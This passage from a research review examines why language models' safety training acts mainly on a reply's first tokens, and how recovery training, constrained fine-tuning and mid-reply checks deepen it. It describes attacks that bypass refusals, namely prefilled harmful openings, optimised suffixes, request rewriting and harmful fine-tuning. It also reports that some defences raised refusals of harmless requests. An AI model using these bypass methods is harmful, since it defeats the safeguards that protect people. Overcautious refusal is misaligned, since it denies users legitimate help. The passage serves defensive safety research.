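π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h_>1 | x, h₁)

In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, safety training lowers the probability of a harmful reply's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The model then never produces the harmful reply by itself, but it always completes the reply if the first token is already in place.

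Less extreme numbers make it easier to compare this with the alternative. Suppose that the base model opens half of its replies to harmful requests in a compliant way, and that 80% of those replies turn out harmful:

| Model | Compliant opening | Harmful continuation after a compliant opening | Harmful reply overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Training changes only the opening | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
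| Training changes only the continuation | 0.5 | 0.0016 | 0.0008 |

Training that changes only how a model opens its replies and training that changes how it continues them both reduce harmful replies from 4,000 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000, so a tester who samples only ordinary replies cannot tell the two models apart. They differ when a reply begins compliantly, either by chance or because somebody supplied the opening. The model that learned only a new opening then gives a harmful answer 80% of the time, compared with 0.16% for the model that learned a new continuation.

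### Evidence from Llama 2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues mainly studied Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT, from 2024. Both models refused in stock phrases. On HEx-PHI, 96.1% of Llama's replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and 96.7% of Gemma's began with "I am unable".

To see how much of the safety such a phrase could account for, Qi and colleagues started the base models' replies with a refusal and let them continue. GPT-4 judged whether the results were harmful. These are the percentages of harmful replies:

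| Base model | No set opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the aligned versions gave harmful replies 0% and 2.1% of the time. A base model with no safety training came close to these rates when its reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot". Base models are trained on many refusals, and the text that follows a refusal rarely fulfils the request. The shorter phrase "I apologize" worked less well, perhaps because an apology can also introduce an answer.

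This experiment shows that changing the opening would be enough to make these models look safe, but not whether their developers' training actually worked this way. The divergence curves provide evidence on that. For both the Llama and the Gemma pair, divergence on harmful answers was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

The curves compare a base model with a chat model, so they reflect everything the chat model learned, including how to answer politely and format lists. Some of the early peak could come from this general training. Qi and colleagues obtained more specific evidence about safety by measuring how often Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content when its reply already began with part of a harmful answer. The rate was almost zero without such a beginning, 42.1% after 5 tokens of one, 51.5% after 10, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40. Most of the loss of safety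 occurred within the first five tokens. The rate also levelled off well below 100%, so the extreme case with a second factor of 1 exaggerates what happened in this model.

Qi and colleagues tested how well refusals survive later training by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. This also suggests that refusals depend mainly on those tokens. If so, further training only has to change a few predictions to undo a refusal.

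### What the examples and rewards leave out

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to training methods that don't account for how far into a reply safe behavior extends. Safety training usually includes demonstrations, in which people write good replies and the model learns to reproduce them. People who decline a request normally do so at once, rather than writing half a set of dangerous instructions and then refusing to continue, so the demonstrations contain no examples of abandoning a harmful answer partway through.

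Reinforcement learning leaves the same gap for a different reason. The model learns from scores on its own replies, so a mistake affects training only if the model makes it while sampling. Suppose demonstrations have already reduced compliant openings to one in a thousand, as in the table above. Out of 10,000 sampled replies to harmful requests, about ten will open compliantly, and about eight of those will become harmful. The other 9,990 don't show what the model would do in the middle of a harmful answer. As compliant openings become rarer, training has fewer chances to correct what follows them, much as the XOR network's reliance on the easy feature left little gradient for learning the harder rule.

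A model that learns to refuse at the first token might also refuse at the fortieth without ever seeing an example of it, because the same weights produce every token. Llama-2-7B-Chat may have learned to refuse late in this way to some extent, since 43% of its replies were not harmful even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer. However, some of those replies may only have been too vague or incoherent to count as harmful.

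### Why confident predictions change little

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* offers an explanation that does not depend on missing examples. Autoregressive consistency is the tendency of a language model to continue a text in the way it began. The proof assumes a very strong form of it. For every training reply y and every ε above zero, there is a position t_c after which the base model is almost certain of each next token:

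p_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y_≤t) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

After "I cannot fulfill your", for example, the base model would be nearly certain that the next word is "request".

When a model is nearly certain, a small change in its weights hardly alters its predictions. A language model first computes a raw score for every token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If one token already has almost all the probability, small changes in the logits make little difference. Let C be a limit on how strongly the logits respond to the weights. The gradient of the predicted probabilities with respect to the weights θ then satisfies:

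‖∇_θ p(· | x, y_≤t)‖ < C√(2ε)

| Probability of the next token | ε | Bound on the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.1C |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.2C |
| 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.5C |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0C |

Training on a refusal therefore mainly affects the first few tokens, where the base model assigns a refusal low probability. Once those tokens have established the refusal, the base model already predicts the rest, so it has little left to learn. The theorem extends this argument from one training step to many, but it assumes limits on the size and number of steps, so it applies only when the weights stay fairly close to those of the base model.

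The paper defines alignment as shallow when the aligned model matches the training data at early token positions and stays close to the base model at late ones. The theorem assumes the first condition and derives the second.

The gradient argument is most useful for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. If the rejected reply is a full harmful answer, training lowers the probability of its later tokens as well as its first, so a lack of examples from the middle of harmful answers cannot explain shallow alignment here. The gradient argument can explain it because the base model is as confident about continuing a harmful answer as about continuing a refusal.

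This method's loss also allows the model to concentrate the change at the start of the reply. The loss depends on the log-probability of the whole rejected reply, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so lowering the first token's log-probability by 10 reduces the loss exactly as much as lowering ten tokens' log-probabilities by 1 each.

Measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption. They covered 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5, far short of near certainty. The paper calls this a "soft analogue" of the assumption and argues that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many different words could come next.

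At a probability of 0.5, however, the bound is uninformative, because the gradient cannot exceed C/2 for any set of predicted probabilities. The bound improves on C/2 only when ε is below 0.125, which requires a probability above 0.875.

The loss for a demonstration gives a better idea of how much the softer version could explain. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct next token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.05, the size is 0.95. For a later token with a probability of 0.98, it is 0.02, about 1/48 as large, but for one with a probability of 0.5, it is 0.5, about half as large. A long refusal has many tokens with probabilities near 0.5, so together they could produce more gradient than the opening.

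Much of the gradient from those later tokens would concern wording, such as whether to write "request" or "instructions". It would also come from text that already begins with a refusal, so it would not directly train the model to abandon a harmful answer it had started. For training on demonstrations, the base model's confidence and the missing examples therefore explain the effect better together than either does alone. The base model already predicts the later tokens of a refusal confidently, which makes them less informative, and the training data lacks the harmful prefixes from which the model would need to recover.

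### Incomplete learning as an alternative explanation

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also explain shallow alignment by weak gradients late in the reply, but they attribute the weakness to the token's position in the reply. They give two reasons. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, which they believe dilutes the gradient as it passes through the attention computations. Early tokens also influence all later predictions, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss. The published version, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026), keeps this explanation.

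Context length alone would not obviously make the effect of safety training drop sharply after the first few tokens. After a 200-token prompt, the first token of a reply has 200 tokens before it and the twentieth has 219. A base model's uncertainty can change much more than that over the same span, because a few words are enough to show that the reply is a refusal.

The two accounts make different predictions about training text in which an unlikely token appears late. If a token's late position weakens the gradient, a refusal at token 50 should be hard to learn in any training example. If the model's confidence in the token weakens it, a refusal that interrupts a harmful answer should produce a strong gradient, because the base model gives that refusal a low probability. Recovery examples contain such refusals, and they extended the effect of safety training in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which favours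 the explanation by confidence. Qi and colleagues also found that training on harmful examples produced the largest losses and gradients at the first tokens, but this result fits both explanations, because those tokens were both early and unlikely under a model trained to refuse.

Bach and colleagues also count what they call base-favoured tokens, those to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. On harmful prompts, they counted about 45 at the first three positions and 35 from position 15 onwards. On harmless prompts, the counts were about 30 and 25. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were explicitly harmful.

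These counts are hard to interpret as a sign of incomplete learning. Probabilities must add up to 1, so any change that makes some tokens more likely makes others less likely, and even complete learning would leave base-favoured tokens. The count is also highest at the start, where safety training had the largest effect. Bach and colleagues attribute the early count to competition between the base and aligned preferences and the later count to insufficient training, so they explain the same measure differently at different positions. The comparison pairs the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some differences may come from changes between the two generations.

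### Newer chat models

Few studies directly compare newer chat models with their base models. Companies with closed models seldom release the base versions, so outside researchers cannot compute the divergence. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose base version is public, Bach and colleagues found that the per-token divergence on HEx-PHI fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones. As with Llama 2, the divergence is larger at early positions, but the chat and base models still differ noticeably at later ones.

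Behavioural tests cover more models. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) measured how often models refused when their reply already began with a harmful answer of a given length. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, 25 tokens of harmful text lowered the refusal rate from nearly 100% to below 10% for the open models they plotted, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens. After 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B-IT refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time on four sets of requests.

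The test counted a refusal only if a typical phrase such as "I cannot" appeared within the next 50 tokens. A model that switched to harmless content without such a phrase, or refused only after 60 tokens, would count as a failure. These rates may therefore overstate the loss of safety. Still, if safety training acted equally at every position, a model would be unlikely to refuse almost always at the start and almost never at token 25.

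Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models still represented the danger at that point. They inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into partly finished replies, then trained a linear classifier on the model's internal values at that marker. The classifier separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy on held-out data. A classifier trained on the values at the last token the model had written did consistently worse. So the models could still represent that a reply they were continuing was harmful, but this had little effect on the next token.

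*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar concentration by comparing Qwen3-0.6B, a small model released in 2025, with a copy of the same model that was also instructed to be safe. On 500 harmful examples, their predictions diverged most within the first 10 tokens of the response, and the divergence decayed after position 30. This measures where a safety instruction changes the model's predictions, which may differ from where its original safety training changed them.

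The type of token mattered as well as its position. Words such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and markers for titles and bold text, had a larger divergence than position alone would predict. Divergence may therefore be concentrated at the start partly because replies usually commit to helping or refusing there. A reply that postponed this commitment could have its largest divergence later.

*SafeSteer* (2026) provides weaker evidence about Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A method for finding safety-related tokens selected mostly line breaks when it used text from the unmodified model. *SafeSteer* attributes this failure to safety behaviour being concentrated in the very first tokens, but it could have other causes.

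### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so its first output tokens aren't the first tokens of the answer. It could begin with "Okay", consider the request for several paragraphs and then refuse. In that case, the divergence might be large at the start of the reasoning, at the start of the answer or anywhere in between.

The start of the response still matters in some of these models. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied three models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and compared each with an ordinary chat model from the same family. They identified directions in the models' internal values that correspond to refusal, then measured how far the values at each token pointed in those directions, averaged over all layers. On harmful prompts, this refusal signal in the reasoning models partly resembled that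 in the chat models while they processed the request, but it dropped at the first token the reasoning models generated.

The size of the drop varied a good deal. Yang and colleagues measured how much the gap between the two models in each pair widened from the last prompt token to the first generated token, relative to the average strength of the signals. The increase was 189% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair, 100% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair and only 20% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair.

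In the two smaller models, most replies began with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused, so an agreeable first word did not guarantee compliance. Still, starting the reasoning with a single safety-related word lowered the rate of unsafe replies on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Longer safety phrases were often less effective than the single word.

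These results are only indirect evidence about safety training. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that DeepSeek documents no safety-specific training for the distilled models, which learned from about 800,000 examples written by R1. The models' weak refusals may come from reasoning examples that begin agreeably rather than from shallow safety training.

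Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether reasoning changes the decision to refuse in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a linear classifier on each model's internal values at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. They measured how often the classifier ranked a random refusal above a random compliant answer, where guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 when they evaluated harmful and harmless prompts separately. Predictions based only on which word came first were close to chance.

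The internal signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end. Much of the information that predicts the final decision is therefore available before the model writes any reasoning.

Ri and colleagues measured how much the rest of the reasoning could still change the decision by cutting the reasoning off after a given fraction and sampling eight final answers from that point. If a fraction q of the answers are refusals, the remaining uncertainty is 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when the answers are evenly split and 0 when they all agree. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average uncertainty was already below 0.2, which is close to the 0.19 given by q = 0.05. Turning the reasoning off left the majority decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

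Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning samples contained at least one apparent reversal between refusing and complying, but 71% to 92% of these reversals had no statistically significant effect on the final answer. Ri and colleagues point out that an early decision is not necessarily bad, because many requests are clear enough to judge at once. The more worrying result is that reasoning did not reduce both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals in any of the four models, since a reduction in one came with an increase in the other.

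Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled several chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and found a larger role for reasoning. In all four models they tested, which included GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B, the final outcome varied less once they fixed the chain of thought. They then examined 32 prompts per model for which different chains led to opposite outcomes. In a distilled Llama model, much of the uncertainty about the outcome often disappeared after the first sentence. For one prompt, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually.

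The two studies are compatible. Ri and colleagues averaged over large sets of prompts, many of which a model treats the same way every time, while Yamaguchi and colleagues selected the prompts on which the reasoning made the greatest difference. Both studies locate the decision to refuse, but they do not directly measure token depth, because neither reports a token-by-token comparison of a model's predictions before and after safety training.

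Two methods that train models to reason about safety do report such comparisons, and neither produced the usual early peak. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a high divergence from the base model throughout the reasoning and answer on safety prompts, and a low one on general prompts. The low divergence on general prompts makes it less likely that the training simply changed the model's style everywhere. In *ShallowDefend*, the divergence peaks near the decision and then gradually disappears, so training still acts on a limited part of the output, but no longer on the opening. An early peak is therefore a common result of how developers train language models, and different training can avoid it.

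### A shortcut in training

Changing only the opening is easy because the base model can already continue a refusal, but it is not necessarily the ideal solution. Reinforcement learning often penalizes moving away from the starting model, as measured by the KL divergence over whole replies. The ideal solution then multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the earlier example, the starting model opened compliantly half the time and continued harmfully after 80% of those openings. With a factor of 0.0012 for harmful replies and 1 for safe ones, the overall probability of a harmful reply again falls to 0.0008, but the ideal model also gives a harmful answer after only 0.5% of compliant openings.

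The ideal solution is less safe after a compliant opening if the starting model more consistently continues such openings harmfully. If the starting model did so 99.9% of the time, the ideal model would still do so about 55% of the time. In the 80% example, though, the objective favours a deep solution. Training can still produce a shallow one because it rarely samples compliant openings, so mistakes after them have almost no effect on the average reward.

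Safety training can act mainly on the first few tokens even if the model does not rely on surface cues to recognise harmful requests. Ri and colleagues trained a classifier to predict refusals from the model's internal values near the end of the prompt, after the model had processed the whole request. Those values could reflect a sound judgement of what the user is asking for, or merely the presence of a word like "bomb". The classifier does not distinguish between these possibilities, because it was trained to predict whether the model would refuse, not whether refusing was correct.

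## What carries safety training to later tokens

Safety training can reach later tokens if its examples include replies that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on these "recovery examples". Other researchers have since tried penalties on certain tokens, checks during generation and an explicit decision before the reply. None of these methods adds layers to the network.

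### Training on interrupted answers

A recovery example combines a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The trainer keeps the first k tokens of the harmful answer, puts the refusal directly after them and trains the model to write the refusal. The refusal may interrupt a list of instructions in the middle of a sentence. Ordinary safety training rarely includes such texts.

Qi and colleagues used 256 of these triplets. Half of the time they set k to 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise they drew k at random from 1 to 100. About 30% of the safety examples therefore had a harmful opening of more than 40 tokens. To preserve the model's usefulness, they added harmless instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca, paired with the replies that the original model gave to them. The loss was:

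L = 0.2 × average of [−ln π(r | x, h_≤k)] + 0.8 × average of [−ln π(y′ | x′)]

Here h_≤k is the harmful opening, x′ is a harmless instruction, and y′ is the reply to it. The first term includes only the refusal tokens. The harmful opening serves as context, so the model learns to refuse after it without learning to write it.

After this training, the per-token divergence from the base model was much higher at the later positions of harmful answers. The model also behaved more safely. These are the percentages of harmful replies:

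| Test | Requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply begins with 5 tokens of a harmful answer | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply begins with 10 tokens | HEx-PHI | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Reply begins with 20 tokens | HEx-PHI | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Reply begins with 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix after the request | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix after the request | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
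| Varied sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

An optimised suffix is a string, found by automatic search, that makes a compliant opening more likely when added to the end of a request. Varying the sampling settings changes how randomly the program picks tokens, so some replies lack the usual refusal by chance.

General usefulness fell only slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%. But AlpacaEval doesn't measure unnecessary refusals, and Zhang and colleagues report that recovery training made Llama-2 refuse more harmless requests.

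*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* shows that the improvement came mainly from placing harmful openings before the refusals, not from training on more refusals. It compares two copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one trained further on plain refusals and the other on the same refusals after 50-token harmful openings. When a reply began with 25 tokens of a harmful answer, the first copy produced harmful content 75.3% of the time and the second 3.8%. With 100 tokens, the rates were 84.3% and 20.9%, so the harmful openings helped less when the harmful text was longer than in training.

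### Where recovery training remains weak

Optimised suffixes still worked on the recovery-trained model in 18% to 19% of cases. These attacks can search for suffixes that work on a particular model, while the other test used the same harmful openings before and after training. Rewriting the request can also defeat recovery training. When Zhang and colleagues tested AutoDAN, an automatic method for rewriting requests, it succeeded 94% of the time on a recovery-trained version of Gemma-2-9B-IT and 92% of the time on the unmodified model.

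Long harmful openings also remain a problem. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the recovery-trained Gemma model refused between 47% and 61% of the time on four sets of requests. The unmodified model almost never refused, so the training had a large effect well into the reply, but a model whose safety did not depend on position would refuse about as often after 500 tokens as after five.

Fine-tuning the model for another purpose can also erase the gains. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the recovery-trained Gemma model's refusal rate from 90% to 10% when replies began with 100 harmful tokens. Bach and colleagues found a more lasting benefit in Llama-2-7B-Chat. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the recovery-trained version scored 4.4 on their measure of harmfulness, compared with 21.4 for the ordinary version.

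These two results may be compatible. Bach and colleagues used ordinary harmful requests, while Zhang and colleagues supplied a long harmful opening. Fine-tuning could remove refusals late in a reply but leave most refusals at the start intact. The experiments also used different models and datasets, so comparing them does not settle the question.

Deliberately harmful fine-tuning is harder to resist. Qi and colleagues found that it could still undo the safety of their recovery-trained model, although in several cases that model gave fewer harmful replies than the original did after the same fine-tuning.

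*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* also objects more generally that a reply can open with an intact refusal and still turn harmful late, so token depth is only part of the problem.

### Protecting the first tokens during later fine-tuning

Recovery training makes safety less dependent on the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues also tried a method that leaves this dependence in place but is meant to keep the first few tokens from changing when someone fine-tunes the model.

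Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the training replies. The modified loss multiplies the gradient at each position t by a weight:

w_t = 2 / (1 + ρ_t^β_t), where ρ_t = π_new(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_aligned(y_t | x, y_<t)

The ratio ρ_t compares the token's current probability with its probability before fine-tuning. It starts at 1, which makes the weight 1, so the first step is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. As the token becomes more likely, the weight falls. The constant β_t controls how fast it falls, and Qi and colleagues set it much higher for the first five tokens than for the rest:

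| Position in the reply | β | Weight once the token is 10 times as likely | Weight once it is 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 2 to 5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 6 onwards | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Training can therefore keep changing the probabilities of later tokens almost freely, but it has little further effect on tokens 2 to 5 once their probabilities have changed moderately.

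The modified loss blocked most of the damage from harmful fine-tuning. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 88.9% of the time with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the modified one. For Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can cause similar damage by accident. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Samsum, a dataset of chat conversations and their summaries, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the modified loss, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries scored almost as well (50.1, compared with 51.7 for the ordinary loss). Gemma did not have this problem. Its rate was 2.0% with the ordinary loss and 2.4% with the modified one.

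The success of such a narrow constraint is further evidence that these models' refusals depended heavily on their first few tokens. But the constraint does not increase token depth, because it gives the model no practice in refusing later in a response. A user who could supply a harmful opening would probably still get a harmful answer. The method also works only if the organisation running the fine-tuning chooses the loss, since someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune with an ordinary loss.

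### Checking for harm during the reply

Zhang and colleagues' method, Any-Depth Alignment, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It relies on their finding that a linear classifier can detect harmful content late in a reply if it uses the model's internal values at a newly inserted marker of the kind that normally opens the assistant's turn.

The simpler version needs no classifier. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation, inserts the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software ends the reply with that refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original reply.

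The marker makes a late position resemble the start of a reply, where safety training has its strongest effect. The model also has more evidence of harm than it had in the original request, because the harmful text written so far is now part of the conversation. The method uses token-shallow alignment repeatedly instead of trying to deepen it.

In the other version, a classifier reads the internal values at the marker, and the software stops the reply if the classifier detects harm. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, with a reading every 25 tokens over the first 500 tokens of each reply. These are the refusal rates for Gemma-2-9B-IT after 500 tokens of a harmful answer:

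| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Inserted marker | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Inserted marker with classifier | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The comparison slightly favours the classifier, because it only has to flag the text as harmful, while the recovery-trained model has to write a recognisable refusal within 50 tokens. This difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

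The classifier still caught close to 100% of harmful replies after 2,500 harmful tokens. Fine-tuning also weakened it less than it weakened recovery training. After 1,000 steps on harmless data, the classifier still caught more than 99% of harmful replies at 100 tokens, and after fine-tuning on harmful data, it caught about 90% with Gemma-2-9B-IT. So fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while leaving much of its information about whether a reply is harmful.

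Asking the model whether its previous response was harmful also worked well on Gemma, with refusal rates of 95% to 99% in the same test. But on XSTest's harmless requests with alarming words, the question led to a refusal 20.6% of the time, while the classifier stopped only 0.4% of replies. The question also worked poorly with reasoning models.

Each check with the classifier takes about 25 milliseconds. Some harmful text can still reach the user before the next check. The classifier also needs access to the model's internal values, which many commercial services do not provide. The simpler version does not need that access, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95% after 500 harmful tokens. Neither version protects a model that people run on their own computers, because those users can switch the checks off.

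Any-Depth Alignment also leaves the model's ordinary next-token probabilities unchanged. Measuring per-token divergence would therefore still show shallow alignment, even though the complete system stops most harmful replies.

### Penalising tokens that the base model prefers

Bach and colleagues extend safety training to later tokens by targeting base-favoured tokens, those to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. They first tested this without further training, by lowering these tokens' logits at each step of a reply in proportion to the difference between the two models' logits. When replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began with four harmful tokens, this cut the rate of harmful replies from 47.5% to 0.2%.

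The result suggests that the aligned model's predictions still favoured safer replies late in the text, but too weakly to change the outcome. Amplifying the difference between the aligned and base models was enough to change it, but also raised the per-token divergence between them from 1.8 to about 10 at early positions and from 0.5 to about 6 at later ones.

Running two models for every token is expensive, so Bach and colleagues then trained a similar effect into the aligned model. On 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, they selected the 100 most strongly base-favoured tokens at each position and penalised the squares of their logits. To preserve the model's abilities, they also trained it on mathematics problems to match a "teacher" with these logits:

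teacher = 1.2 × aligned − 0.2 × base

If a token has a logit of 3 in the aligned model and 1 in the base model, the teacher's logit is 3.4, so the gap to the base model grows from 2 to 2.4. Where the two models have the same logits, the teacher has them too, so it cannot create a difference late in a reply if none exists. The penalty on harmful examples therefore probably accounts for most of the added safety.

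The penalty is a blunt tool. It pulls logits towards zero, which makes a token with a positive logit less likely but can make one with a negative logit more likely. It nevertheless reduced harmful replies in all four models that Bach and colleagues tested with harmful openings:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
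| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on five tests of general ability changed by at most 1.2 points. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, 0.8% of replies were still harmful with recovery examples, so the new method had almost no advantage over them. The new method was much less effective on Qwen-2.5, which still gave harmful replies almost half the time.

These results show that the method can work, but they do not confirm Bach and colleagues' explanation of shallow alignment. Safety training may have missed the tokens that the base model favours late in harmful answers because of their position, because the base model was already confident, or because the training data contained no such answers. Penalising those tokens could help in any of these cases.

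### Making an explicit decision first

*ShallowDefend* keeps safety training focused on a short part of the output but changes what the model writes there. The model first describes the user's likely intent, then states whether it will comply or refuse, and then replies. The method targets conversations in which a user spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

An explicit decision makes reinforcement learning simpler. The training conversations come from requests already known to be harmful or harmless, so a program can check the decision without a reward model. The model receives a reward of 1 if the decision is correct and a reply follows it, and 0 otherwise. A second version uses a separate classifier to score the reply, and also gives the model the option of steering the conversation somewhere safe.

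Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 59.9% safe replies across five sets of multi-turn conversations. Instructions to assess and decide raised the average to 66.3%, and training with the rule-based reward raised it to 90.4%. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 46.1%, 71.8% and 93.4%. Training produced most of Llama's improvement, but the instructions alone produced more than half of Qwen's.

The trained models also refused more harmless requests on XSTest, up from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. Some of the added safety may come from a greater tendency to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

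In this format, the decision matters more than the assessment. Removing the decision lowered safety on every set of conversations, and on attacks written by people, safety fell below that of the unmodified model. Removing the assessment did less harm and mainly increased unnecessary refusals.

The reply depends on the decision. When the researchers replaced a model's decision with the opposite one, its replies became safer or less safe to match, although training reduced this effect. Someone who can write the start of a model's output could also try to supply a false decision. *ShallowDefend* makes better use of the early tokens, but the model still depends on a short part of its output.

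### Would more layers help?

Recovery training reduced the Llama model's harmful replies after a five-token opening from 42.1% to 2.8% without adding layers, so a lack of layers cannot have caused the original failure. The original network could represent safer behaviour at later tokens, but its training had not produced it.

Extra layers would also not direct safety training to later tokens, because they would act on the first token as much as on the fortieth.

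The classifier results also support this. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless replies were easy to separate by layer 15 using the values at an inserted marker, so the network had computed useful information about harm well before its last layer. The separation was much poorer at ordinary tokens. These results alone do not rule out that more layers would help there, but recovery training shows that more layers are not always necessary.

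The theory in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* gives no reason to expect more layers to help, and one reason to suspect they could make the problem worse. It bounds the gradient at late positions by C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the logits respond to the weights and ε reflects the base model's uncertainty about the next token. The architecture enters the formula only through C. Extra layers might raise or lower C, but nothing in the theory suggests they would make the model respond more strongly at late positions than at early ones.

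Extra layers could also make the base model better at predicting text, which would reduce ε and the upper bound on the gradient. Ordinary safety training might then change later tokens even less. But the actual gradient does not necessarily shrink when its upper bound does, and the bound is uninformative at the probabilities near 0.5 that the researchers measured in real models.

Greater confidence could instead strengthen the gradient from recovery examples, because the model would assign an even lower probability to a refusal that interrupts an answer. A more confident model might therefore learn less about later tokens from ordinary refusals but still learn a great deal from recovery examples.

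Changing the base model's training could be more useful than making the model larger. *Beyond Safe Data* proposes adding regular safety reflection during pretraining, which might make a base model less likely to continue harmful text. The paper still describes deep alignment as an open challenge.

More layers could help when recognising harm requires a long computation. For example, a reply might describe several harmless steps that become dangerous only in a certain order, and a network with few layers might be unable to track that order in one pass. Recovery examples could not fully solve this, because the model could not detect when a refusal was needed. The same network would have this problem at the first token if the request already contained all the steps, so the failure would come from having too few layers for the task, not from token-shallow alignment.

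### Evidence from larger models

A limited search found no study that measures how token depth changes with the number of layers, or even with overall model size. Bach and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work.

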